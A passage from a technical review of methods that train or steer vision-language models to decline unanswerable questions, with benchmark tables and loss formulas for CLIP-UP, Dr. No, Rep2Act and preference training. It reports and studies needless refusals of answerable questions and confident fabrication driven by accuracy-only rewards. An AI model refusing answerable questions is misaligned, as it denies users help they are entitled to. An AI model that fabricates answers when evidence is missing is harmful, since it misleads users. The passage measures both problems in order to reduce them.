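Training changes only the converting layer. For multiple-choice questions, Vardi and colleagues created a training set of answerable questions, absent-answer items, incompatible-options items and mismatched pairs. The target reply is the correct option for an answerable question and "I cannot answer" for the rest. They also tried feeding the correlation vectors into LoRA, a set of small trainable additions to a model's weights, but because that version changes the weights, it could also change the model's behavior on other tasks.

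Vardi and colleagues suggest that CLIP helps a VLM that already receives the image because VLMs lack a summary of how well the whole image matches the text. LLaVA, for instance, takes the features of separate patches from the next-to-last layer of its CLIP encoder. CLIP-UP instead uses the final summary vector, which CLIP is trained to make comparable with text.

According to *CLIP-UP*, which appeared at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026, the method significantly improved several models on both multiple-choice and open questions, and outperformed other methods without harming other tasks. He and Chen got less favorable results when they tested their own implementation of the method with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on benchmarks that differed from the training data.

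| Method | TUBench, correct actions | UNK-VQA, correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| CLIP-UP | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| LVLM-LP | 53.3% | 54.7% |

CLIP-UP gained about two points on TUBench and half a point on UNK-VQA, where always declining would score 53.8%. These results are consistent with the original ones because the benchmarks test different failures. A summary of the whole image should help a model detect that a question about runners doesn't match a photograph of a kitchen. It should help much less when a question asks for the expiry date on a jar, because that question matches a photograph of the jar whether or not the print is legible.

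CLIP-UP could also learn the missing-option shortcut, because an empty slot would reveal that an option had been removed. Its answerable and unanswerable training questions therefore need the same number of options.

### Steering with a few internal features

Hasanov and colleagues' method, Dr. No, changes the model's activations while the model processes the prompt. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. For LLaVA-1.6, each activation has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 32,768 features. Each feature has a direction, and adding that direction to an activation strengthens the feature. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular object or a tendency to decline to answer.

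Hasanov and colleagues took 5,000 answerable questions from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs, and made four unanswerable versions of each, for a total of 20,000. One version swapped the image, one asked about an object that wasn't there, one added a false premise, and one removed the correct option. Every question had an "Unanswerable" option in a random position.

Features were chosen by comparing their average activation on unanswerable examples where LLaVA chose "Unanswerable" with their average activation on answerable examples where it chose the correct answer. The features whose activation was higher on the unanswerable examples by the largest margin became the abstention features, and those whose activation was higher on the answerable examples by the largest margin became the commitment features. The final method uses three of each.

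**Building the steering vector.** The vector adds the abstention directions and subtracts the commitment directions:

v = α (Σ d_abstain − Σ d_commit)

Each direction has length 1, and α sets the strength.

**Setting the gate.** Adding the full vector to every prompt would make the model more cautious about all questions. A gate, g, therefore scales it according to how active the abstention features already are at the end of the prompt. If u is their average activation,

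g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

Here τ is halfway between the typical values of u for abstention examples and answered examples, and T is a quarter of the distance between those values. The gate is therefore 0.88 for a typical abstention example and 0.12 for a typical answered one.

**Changing the activations.** In one layer, Dr. No adds g × v to the activation at every position of the prompt, including those that represent the image. It adds nothing to the activations of the reply.

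In a timing test on ten questions, this increased running time by about 1% and memory use by half a gigabyte. The table compares the LLaVA-1.6 results with those of two simpler methods. Dense steering uses the same kind of vector but builds it from the raw activations, without a sparse autoencoder.

| Method | UNK-VQA, harmonic mean | Absent-answer, dual | Incompatible-options, dual | Mismatched, dual |
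|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 35.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Log-probability threshold | 36.7% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| Dense steering | 38.2% | 25.9% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| Dr. No | 38.7% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rates rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. With random features it was only 35.6%, so the choice of features matters. Dr. No's advantage over simpler methods is small. Dense steering came within half a point of its harmonic mean, and adding a constant bonus of 2 to the abstention option would have given 38.0%.

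Dr. No did best on mismatched pairs but trailed the confidence threshold by 11 points on absent-answer items. Hasanov and colleagues explain that the image and question in these items still fit together and imply an answer. The model has to notice that this answer isn't listed, which is closer to checking the options than to recognising missing evidence.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a quarter of the unanswerable examples used to find the features were themselves missing their correct option. Filtering may explain why these examples didn't help. LLaVA-1.6 often picks a wrong option when the right one is absent, and the filter removed every example where it did so. The selected features may therefore come mostly from the other three alterations.

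On Qwen3.5-2B, steering with Dr. No raised dual accuracy on mismatched pairs from 31.2% to 50.7%, but an entropy threshold reached 55.9%. Dr. No did better on incompatible-options items, by 58.5% to 56.9%. Averaged over the three kinds of item, thresholds beat Dr. No on both models.

The features may reflect the model's upcoming choice more than the state of the evidence. In layer 24 of LLaVA-1.6, the best single feature separated the two groups of examples with an AUROC of 99.8%. But the filter kept only examples where the model chose "Unanswerable" in one group and an answer in the other, so a feature that simply prepares that choice would separate them just as well. The effect of strong dense steering is consistent with this explanation. At the highest strength tested in layer 16, the model declined 99.5% of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions and answered only 0.1% of the answerable ones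 correctly.

To check that the features weren't tied to the word "Unanswerable", Hasanov and colleagues also tested Dr. No with the two renamed options described earlier and reported that it still helped by more than three points each time. The published accuracies support this for "No listed answer is supported by the image". For "The image does not provide enough information", the published baseline is inconsistent and the accuracies imply instead that steering lowered the harmonic mean by two points, so the test doesn't establish whether the features depend on the word.

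Dr. No's gate allows strong steering only when the abstention features are already active, which limits what the method can do about confident fabrications. If the model answers "coffee" without activating those features, the gate stays nearly closed and the answer probably won't change. Dr. No is better suited to questions the model is already close to declining.

It also needs different settings for different questions. The best configuration on validation data used layer 24 and a strength of 5 for UNK-VQA, but layer 16 and a strength of 2 for MM-UPD. A product receives all kinds of questions through the same interface, so its developer can't choose a setting for each benchmark. The developer should instead fix one layer and strength on a realistic mixture of questions, and compare the result with a confidence threshold tuned on the same mixture.

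## Training models to abstain

Steering and probes don't change a model's weights, so its underlying tendency to answer remains. Training can change that tendency. The developer has to decide which unanswerable questions to include in the training data, how many to include, and what responses the model should learn to give.

### Why a guess usually pays

In *instruction tuning*, a developer gives the model an image, a question and a target reply, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. If nearly every target is an answer, the model is rarely trained to decline. Miyai and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-NeXT did badly when "None of the above" was the right choice because its multiple-choice training questions may never have had that as the correct option. They also suggest that LLaVA-NeXT declines more often than older open models because its developers trained it partly on replies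 from GPT-4V. Both explanations are guesses, since the developers had not published the full training recipe.

Grading adds a second incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns nothing. This is the case c = 0 of the threshold rule in the section on prompts, where the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the general result that confident guesses usually outscore admissions of uncertainty under such scoring. Accuracy scoring affects the model directly if a developer uses it as the reward in training, and indirectly if the developer uses it to choose which version to release.

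### Which questions, and how many

Developers were adding negative examples to visual training data before MM-UPD. The 2023 dataset LRV-Instruction, for example, mixed ordinary instructions with ones about things that weren't in the image. A model trained on such data can learn to deny a false premise, but that doesn't prepare it to abstain when a label is present but too small to read.

Miyai and colleagues built their training data from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset that doesn't overlap with their test. Their best mixture was 60% ordinary questions, 20% absent-answer items and 20% mismatched pairs, and 10,000 examples were enough. Some copies of each unsolvable item included an abstention option, and the others had "I cannot answer" as the target reply. They varied the number of options from two to four, which should make the missing-option shortcut harder to learn. They trained LoRA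 adapters and left the original weights fixed.

The table compares the models' dual accuracy after this training with their two earlier results, one without any hint and one with an instruction in the prompt.

| Item | 13B: no hint | 13B: instruction | 13B: trained | 34B: no hint | 34B: instruction | 34B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-answer | 18.3% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% |
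| Incompatible-options | 31.4% | 57.8% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.3% |
| Mismatched | 29.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 53.4% | 72.5% | 70.2% |

Training beat the prompt instruction in five of the six comparisons, but by only 2 to 11 points. For the smaller model, the one-sentence instruction produced most of the improvement that training did.

The mixture contains no incompatible-options items because they were unnecessary for training the model. Miyai and colleagues found this by training LLaVA-NeXT-34B on ordinary questions plus one kind of unsolvable item at a time. The figures are again dual accuracy.

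| Unsolvable items in training | Absent-answer | Incompatible-options | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.2% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Absent-answer only | 66.5% | 72.9% | 51.7% |
| Incompatible-options only | 45.2% | 74.4% | 26.7% |
| Mismatched only | 52.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Absent-answer and mismatched | 63.8% | 73.3% | 70.2% |

Training on any one of the three kinds of item taught the model to reject incompatible options, but nothing else transferred between kinds. Training on absent-answer items didn't help with mismatched pairs, or vice versa, and training on incompatible options alone halved the score on mismatched pairs. The model may have learned to decline only when the options look absurd, and otherwise to choose a letter as the training format required. A developer who wants a model to notice illegible labels should therefore include examples of them in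 the training data rather than rely on an easier kind of unanswerable question.

The method used to remove evidence from an image also matters. Adding noise to clear photographs is easy, and a method called CSP adds it to the important objects. Reddy and colleagues object that this teaches a model to associate doubt with degraded pixels. A photograph can be sharp and still lack the evidence needed to answer, for example when a jar's label is turned away from the camera.

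Miyai and colleagues tried four training mixtures, in which the share of unsolvable items ranged from zero to two thirds. As the share rose, the models declined more unsolvable items but got fewer ordinary questions right. The share that scores best on a test weighting both kinds equally is probably too high for a product. Suppose that half of the training questions are unanswerable, and that a certain kind of question about a blurry image is equally common in both halves. If only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, and each group otherwise resembles its counterpart in training, a user's question of that kind has a 5% chance of being unanswerable. A model that has learned the training proportions will treat the chance as 50%. The developer can correct for this by lowering the share of unanswerable questions in training or by adjusting the model's cutoff for abstaining after training.

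### Why absent-answer items and the small model lagged

After training, LLaVA-NeXT-34B was still about 20 points below its ceiling on absent-answer items, compared with 7 points on incompatible-options items and 11 on mismatched pairs. It struggled most with questions about structured images, including screenshots of program code, where it hardly ever declined. Training a model to decline doesn't teach it to read code, which it has to do to work out a program's output and reject every option.

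The version trained only on absent-answer items supports this. It declined to answer 96.4% of incompatible-options items but only 73.9% of absent-answer items, the type it was trained on, so a general tendency to answer doesn't explain the lower rate.

After training, LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 16 points lower than the larger model on absent-answer items. Miyai and colleagues conclude that size and capacity matter for this skill. But the smaller model gained far more from training (29 points against 11), and the gap between the two models on ordinary questions is about half as large as the gap that remained on absent-answer items. Two models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

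### What the target reply should say

He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four kinds of target reply and compared the results on VAD-R. The targets were either short, with brief answers and refusals such as "I cannot answer", or detailed, with complete answers and refusals that named the missing evidence. Each length came with or without written reasoning before the reply. *Action accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model correctly chooses between answering and declining, whether or not its answer is right.

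| Target reply | Answer recall | Abstention recall | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 100.0% | 13.3% | 56.7% |
| Short | 98.0% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| Short, with reasoning | 81.3% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Detailed | 92.0% | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 88.0% | 65.3% | 76.7% |

Training on short replies barely changed the model's behavior. On a 300-question test, the other three formats were within three questions of each other in action accuracy and differed mainly in how cautious they made the model. Detailed replies without reasoning kept the most answers of the three and took less compute to generate than replies with reasoning.

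A likely reason short targets are weak is that "I cannot answer" is the same for every photograph, while a target such as "the billboard is too far away and out of focus" gives the model something to connect with the picture. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Training on detailed reasons shuffled among the photographs could test it, because the targets would be just as long but unrelated to the pictures.

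Even with the best of these formats, more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions got a definite answer. According to He and Chen, this happens because the reply doesn't start with an explicit decision. Their method, Rep2Act, adds one.

### How Rep2Act works

Rep2Act trains the model to begin its reply with a single token, A for "answerable" or U for "unanswerable", then write its reasoning, and finally give an answer or a refusal. As in judge-then-answer prompting, the verdict comes first, so the rest of the reply can depend on it.

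Training minimizes a combination of four losses. The first is the usual language-modeling loss, L_LM, which falls as the target reply becomes more likely.

The second trains a *routing head*, a small classifier that reads the answerability signal in the later layers described in the previous section. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the program takes the activations at the last position of the prompt from 11 layers, scales each to length 1 and averages them. A linear layer turns the average into two probabilities, P_H(A) and P_H(U). The loss is

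L_route = −log P_H(correct label)

If the head gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At 0.2 it is 1.61.

The *signed margin loss* acts on the token that the model writes. If v_A and v_U are the model's raw scores for the two tokens,

L_margin = max(0, γ − s(v_A − v_U))

where s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and the target margin γ is 1. Suppose the question is unanswerable and the scores are 5.0 for A and 5.4 for U. The model would already choose U, but only by 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once U leads by a full point, which corresponds to a 73% probability for U if A is the only alternative.

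A model might write U and then give a number anyway. The *route-contrastive loss* is meant to prevent this. The program calculates how surprising the target reply is after the right token and again after the wrong one. N_r is the average negative log-probability per token of the reasoning, and N_a is the same for the final answer. The gap is

g = ½[N_r(wrong) − N_r(right)] + ½[N_a(wrong) − N_a(right)]

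and the loss is

L_RC = max(0, δ − g)

with δ set to 0.1. If the reasoning scores 1.00 after the right token and 1.04 after the wrong one, and the answer scores 0.50 and 0.58, then g is 0.06 and the loss is 0.04. Training then pushes the model to make the rest of its reply depend more on the token.

The total training loss is L_LM + L_route + 0.2 L_margin + L_RC. He and Chen first train the routing head with the rest of the model frozen, then train it together with LoRA adapters. At inference, the program takes a weighted average of the head's probability for A and the probability from the token scores, and inserts A if the result is at least 0.5. The two probabilities have equal weight in the 3-billion-parameter model, but the head's probability has a weight of only 15% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

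### Which parts of Rep2Act matter

The full method raised the smaller model's action accuracy from 56.7% to 86.3% and the larger model's from 59.3% to 88.7%. He and Chen removed the last two losses to see what each contributes to the smaller model.

| Losses added to L_LM and L_route | Action accuracy | Replies that follow the token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| Margin | 78.3% | 89.0% |
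| Route-contrastive | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 99.3% |

Adding either the margin loss or the route-contrastive loss gains about 5 points, and adding both gains 13. They work better together because the margin loss alone made more replies contradict their token, and the route-contrastive loss corrected this.

Plain fine-tuning with the decision token reached 76.7%, no better than fine-tuning on detailed replies without it. He and Chen also tried to use the internal signal more directly, by training the model so that its activations during direct answering scored like those during explicit judgment. This raised the result by 0.66 points, equivalent to two questions.

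The routing head contributes little when the model makes its decision. When He and Chen scored the decisions alone, the smaller model got 86.3% right using only the token scores and 87.3% with the head included. For the larger model, the head made no difference. The head may still help during training, but no ablation removes it while keeping the other losses. Rep2Act's results therefore aren't good evidence that a model needs a special link from its activations to its replies, since a well-trained first token may be enough.

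LVLM-LP, the classifier that uses a frozen model's first-token scores, got 87.3% of the decisions right with the larger model, one percentage point less than Rep2Act. For that model, training mostly improves the reply rather than the decision. In the billboard example, which used the smaller model, Rep2Act gave the right reason for declining and LVLM-LP didn't.

He and Chen also compared different weights for the two extra losses, apparently on the same 300 test questions. The final method uses the weights that scored best. If they chose the weights based on those scores, 86.3% is slightly too favorable.

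### What the training costs

Rep2Act lowered the smaller model's answer recall from 100% to 86.7%, so the model declined 20 of the 150 answerable test questions. If 5% of users' questions were unanswerable and these rates held, about a quarter of its refusals would be correct.

Ordinary benchmarks suggest a smaller loss. He and Chen tested both models on GQA, on POPE, which asks whether objects are present, and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. No score fell by more than 0.4 points for the smaller model or 0.64 for the larger. These figures limit how many correct answers were lost, but they don't measure how often the models refused. The smaller model got about 40% of GQA's questions wrong before training, and it could refuse all of those without losing accuracy. He and Chen also switched off the routing head for these benchmarks, so the tested system differs a little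 from the one used on VAD-R. Counting refusals on the same questions would show how much over-abstention ordinary users would meet.

### Whether it works on other questions

He and Chen describe Rep2Act as generalizing to TUBench and UNK-VQA. Without further training, its decisions were correct on 54.2% of TUBench's questions and 55.4% of UNK-VQA's. Always giving the more common label would score 51.1% and 53.8%. Each test has thousands of questions, so the differences are probably real, but they are much smaller than the 30-point gain on VAD-R.

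TUBench's own protocol, which has separate prompts for each part, gives a better impression. The table averages the four parts.

| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 29.6% | 59.2% | 42.4% |
| Rep2Act, 3B | 53.3% | 64.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.1% | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 66.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.5% | 62.8% | 45.4% |
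| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 42.7% | 64.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 40.3% | 64.7% | 59.4% |

Rep2Act's F1 is higher than GPT-4o's, as He and Chen emphasise, but not higher than GPT-4o mini's, and GPT-4o has higher accuracy than Rep2Act. The F1 comparison means little because a program that declined every question would have the highest F1, averaging about 65%. The OpenAI models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. The newer Qwen3-VL models have lower F1 scores than Rep2Act but about the same accuracy, and their content accuracy is more than 10 points higher.

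On TUBench's photographs, the part most like VAD-R, Rep2Act was less accurate than the untrained model, at 68.2% against 71.4%. With 500 questions the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. Most of the improvement came from tables, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.8%. VAD-R trains a model to decline when something blocks the relevant detail, and the unanswerable tables all have a covered cell. The model may be declining because a cell is covered, whether or not the question needs that cell. Results on TUBench's tables with irrelevant cells covered would settle this, but He and Chen don't report them.

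UNK-VQA's multiple-choice format gives a similar picture. Rep2Act raised accuracy from 18.7% to 28.2%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

The training data could also limit how well the method transfers. Besides 1,226 VAD-R questions, He and Chen used 1,703 answerable school science questions from ScienceQA and 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz. Because all the VizWiz questions were unanswerable, the model could learn the blur shortcut described earlier. He and Chen reduced this risk by excluding the A and U tokens of the ScienceQA and VizWiz examples from the loss, but the model still learned to write the refusals. Adding answerable VizWiz questions would be a simple safeguard.

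### Learning from pairs of replies

Instruction tuning uses only good replies. *Preference training* uses pairs, so a developer can penalise both a fabrication and a needless refusal. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

Here y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π_ref is the probability under a fixed earlier version, β sets the strength, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred reply more than that of the rejected one, with both measured relative to the earlier version.

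Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this to questions a model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge. The photographs are clear, so the results bear only indirectly on cases where the visual evidence is missing. They had LLaVA-1.5 answer each question ten times and counted the question as known if at least 70% of the answers were right. For known questions, the preferred reply was the correct answer and the rejected one was "I don't know". For unknown questions, the preferred reply was "I don't know" and the rejected one was the model's most confident wrong answer.

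They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies, then continued with DPO or one of two related methods, CPO and ORPO. CPO drops the reference model, and ORPO extends the ordinary fine-tuning loss with a term that raises the odds of the preferred reply. The table shows the share of all 3,000 test questions, 40% of which were unknown.

| Training | 7B: correct answers | 7B: warranted refusals | 13B: correct answers | 13B: warranted refusals |
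|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 49.9% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 34.4% | 32.7% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Then DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 50.2% | 6.7% |
| Then CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 44.9% | 19.0% |
| Then ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 20.4% |

After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model declined about four fifths of the unknown questions but lost a quarter of its correct answers. DPO restored those answers but undid most of the refusals. With ORPO, the model kept nearly all of its original answers and declined about a third of the unknown questions.

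Song and colleagues add the two columns for each model to get a "truthful rate", which is the same as decision utility. By this measure, fine-tuning alone scores highest for both models, at 67.1% and 73.5%. Their headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, comes from CPO with a few worked examples in the prompt. Which method is best depends on how harmful a lost answer is compared with a fabrication, which this measure does not account for.

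Preference training has also raised refusals on questions that lack visual evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* compares fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and SimPO (another preference method) on MoHoBench's unanswerable questions. Training increased refusals more than changing the models' activations did, but some trained models both refused and tried to answer in the same reply. A judge that looks only for refusal language would count these replies as abstentions. Prompting is a useful baseline, since an instruction to refuse when evidence was lacking had already raised the three models' refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points.

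MoHoBench is an awkward source of training data because a model trained to refuse the benchmark's subjective questions may also refuse to say what a painting evokes.

### Rewarding doubt that fits the evidence

Reddy and colleagues use GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several of the model's replies to each question, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They study images that could show something harmless or dangerous, such as unlabelled capsules that might be vitamins. A typical question is "How should I store this long term?", which a model can't answer helpfully without assuming what the capsules are.

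The usual reward model scores only the outcome. HumblePRM is a *process reward model*, which scores each step:

1. Perception: does the reply describe the image correctly?
2. Calibration: does its confidence fit that description?
3. Response: is the final reply right?

If a reply correctly notes that the capsules have no label but then declares them safe, the first step passes and the second fails. A score based only on the final answer can't distinguish this error from misreading the picture.

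To train the scorer, Reddy and colleagues had three commercial models write 3,000 replies to clear and ambiguous images. Half were correct, a quarter misdescribed the image, and a quarter drew an overconfident conclusion from a correct description. For comparison, they trained an outcome scorer on the same replies, using only each reply's last label. They then used each scorer to train a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 2,500 questions, 35% of which had ambiguous images.

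Reddy and colleagues report that training with HumblePRM considerably increased how often the model declined because an image was ambiguous. A confident refusal counted as an error, so the model couldn't gain by giving every question the same stock refusal. Accuracy on clear images stayed roughly the same. A larger model, Gemma 4 E4B, also improved.

The two scorers differed only in where the labels were placed, so comparing the models trained with them isolates the effect of scoring each step. But both test sets concern safety, so they don't measure whether the trained model would decline to read a blurred expiry date or needlessly decline to count cups. The ambiguous test images came from early image generators, and each was kept only if three commercial models classified it as ambiguous. Many are unclear because a generator drew them badly, which isn't a common problem in users' photographs.

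Another approach has the model answer instead of abstaining, and rewards it for stating its confidence accurately. Reddy and colleagues place VL-Calibration in this group and object that harmful advice is still harmful when it comes with a low confidence score. This objection is strong when the question is about unlabelled capsules, but weaker when the user asks for a rough count of geese and may want an estimate marked as uncertain.

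### Does training for reasoning make models guess more?

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning by rewarding correct final answers. If every training question has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward, so models will probably learn to guess more. The most direct evidence comes from text-only language models. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, warn that reinforcement fine-tuning can encourage a model to guess or invent missing information when a question is unanswerable.

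Liang and colleagues propose a different reward, which gives the model credit for correct answers to answerable questions and, on unanswerable ones, for declining and correctly stating what is missing. They report that a 3-billion-parameter text model trained this way abstained much better than before, at a level competitive with the far larger DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable questions. Researchers could use VAD-R's reference explanations to try the same reward with images.

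Other text-only evidence points the opposite way. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on maths problems with unreasonable premises. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to the flaws than general models such as GPT-4o, though they often produced very long replies that never reached a conclusion. Working through a problem step by step can expose a contradiction in it, but it might help less with an illegible label, where the question contains no contradiction and more reasoning can't recover the print.

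For VLMs, the evidence on whether reasoning training causes guessing is mostly indirect. QVQ-72B-Preview, a model built for visual reasoning, had the lowest abstention recall in MoHoBench, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to attribute the result to its reasoning training. OpenAI's reasoning models improved sharply on charts with deleted images after training that rewarded them for admitting the problem, though later versions lost much of the gain. So reasoning training doesn't have to produce guessing, at least when the reward covers the kind of missing evidence in the test. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a developer could train two copies of one VLM on the same visual problems, rewarding only correct answers in one and both correct answers and warranted abstentions in the other, then compare both with the original on VAD-R.
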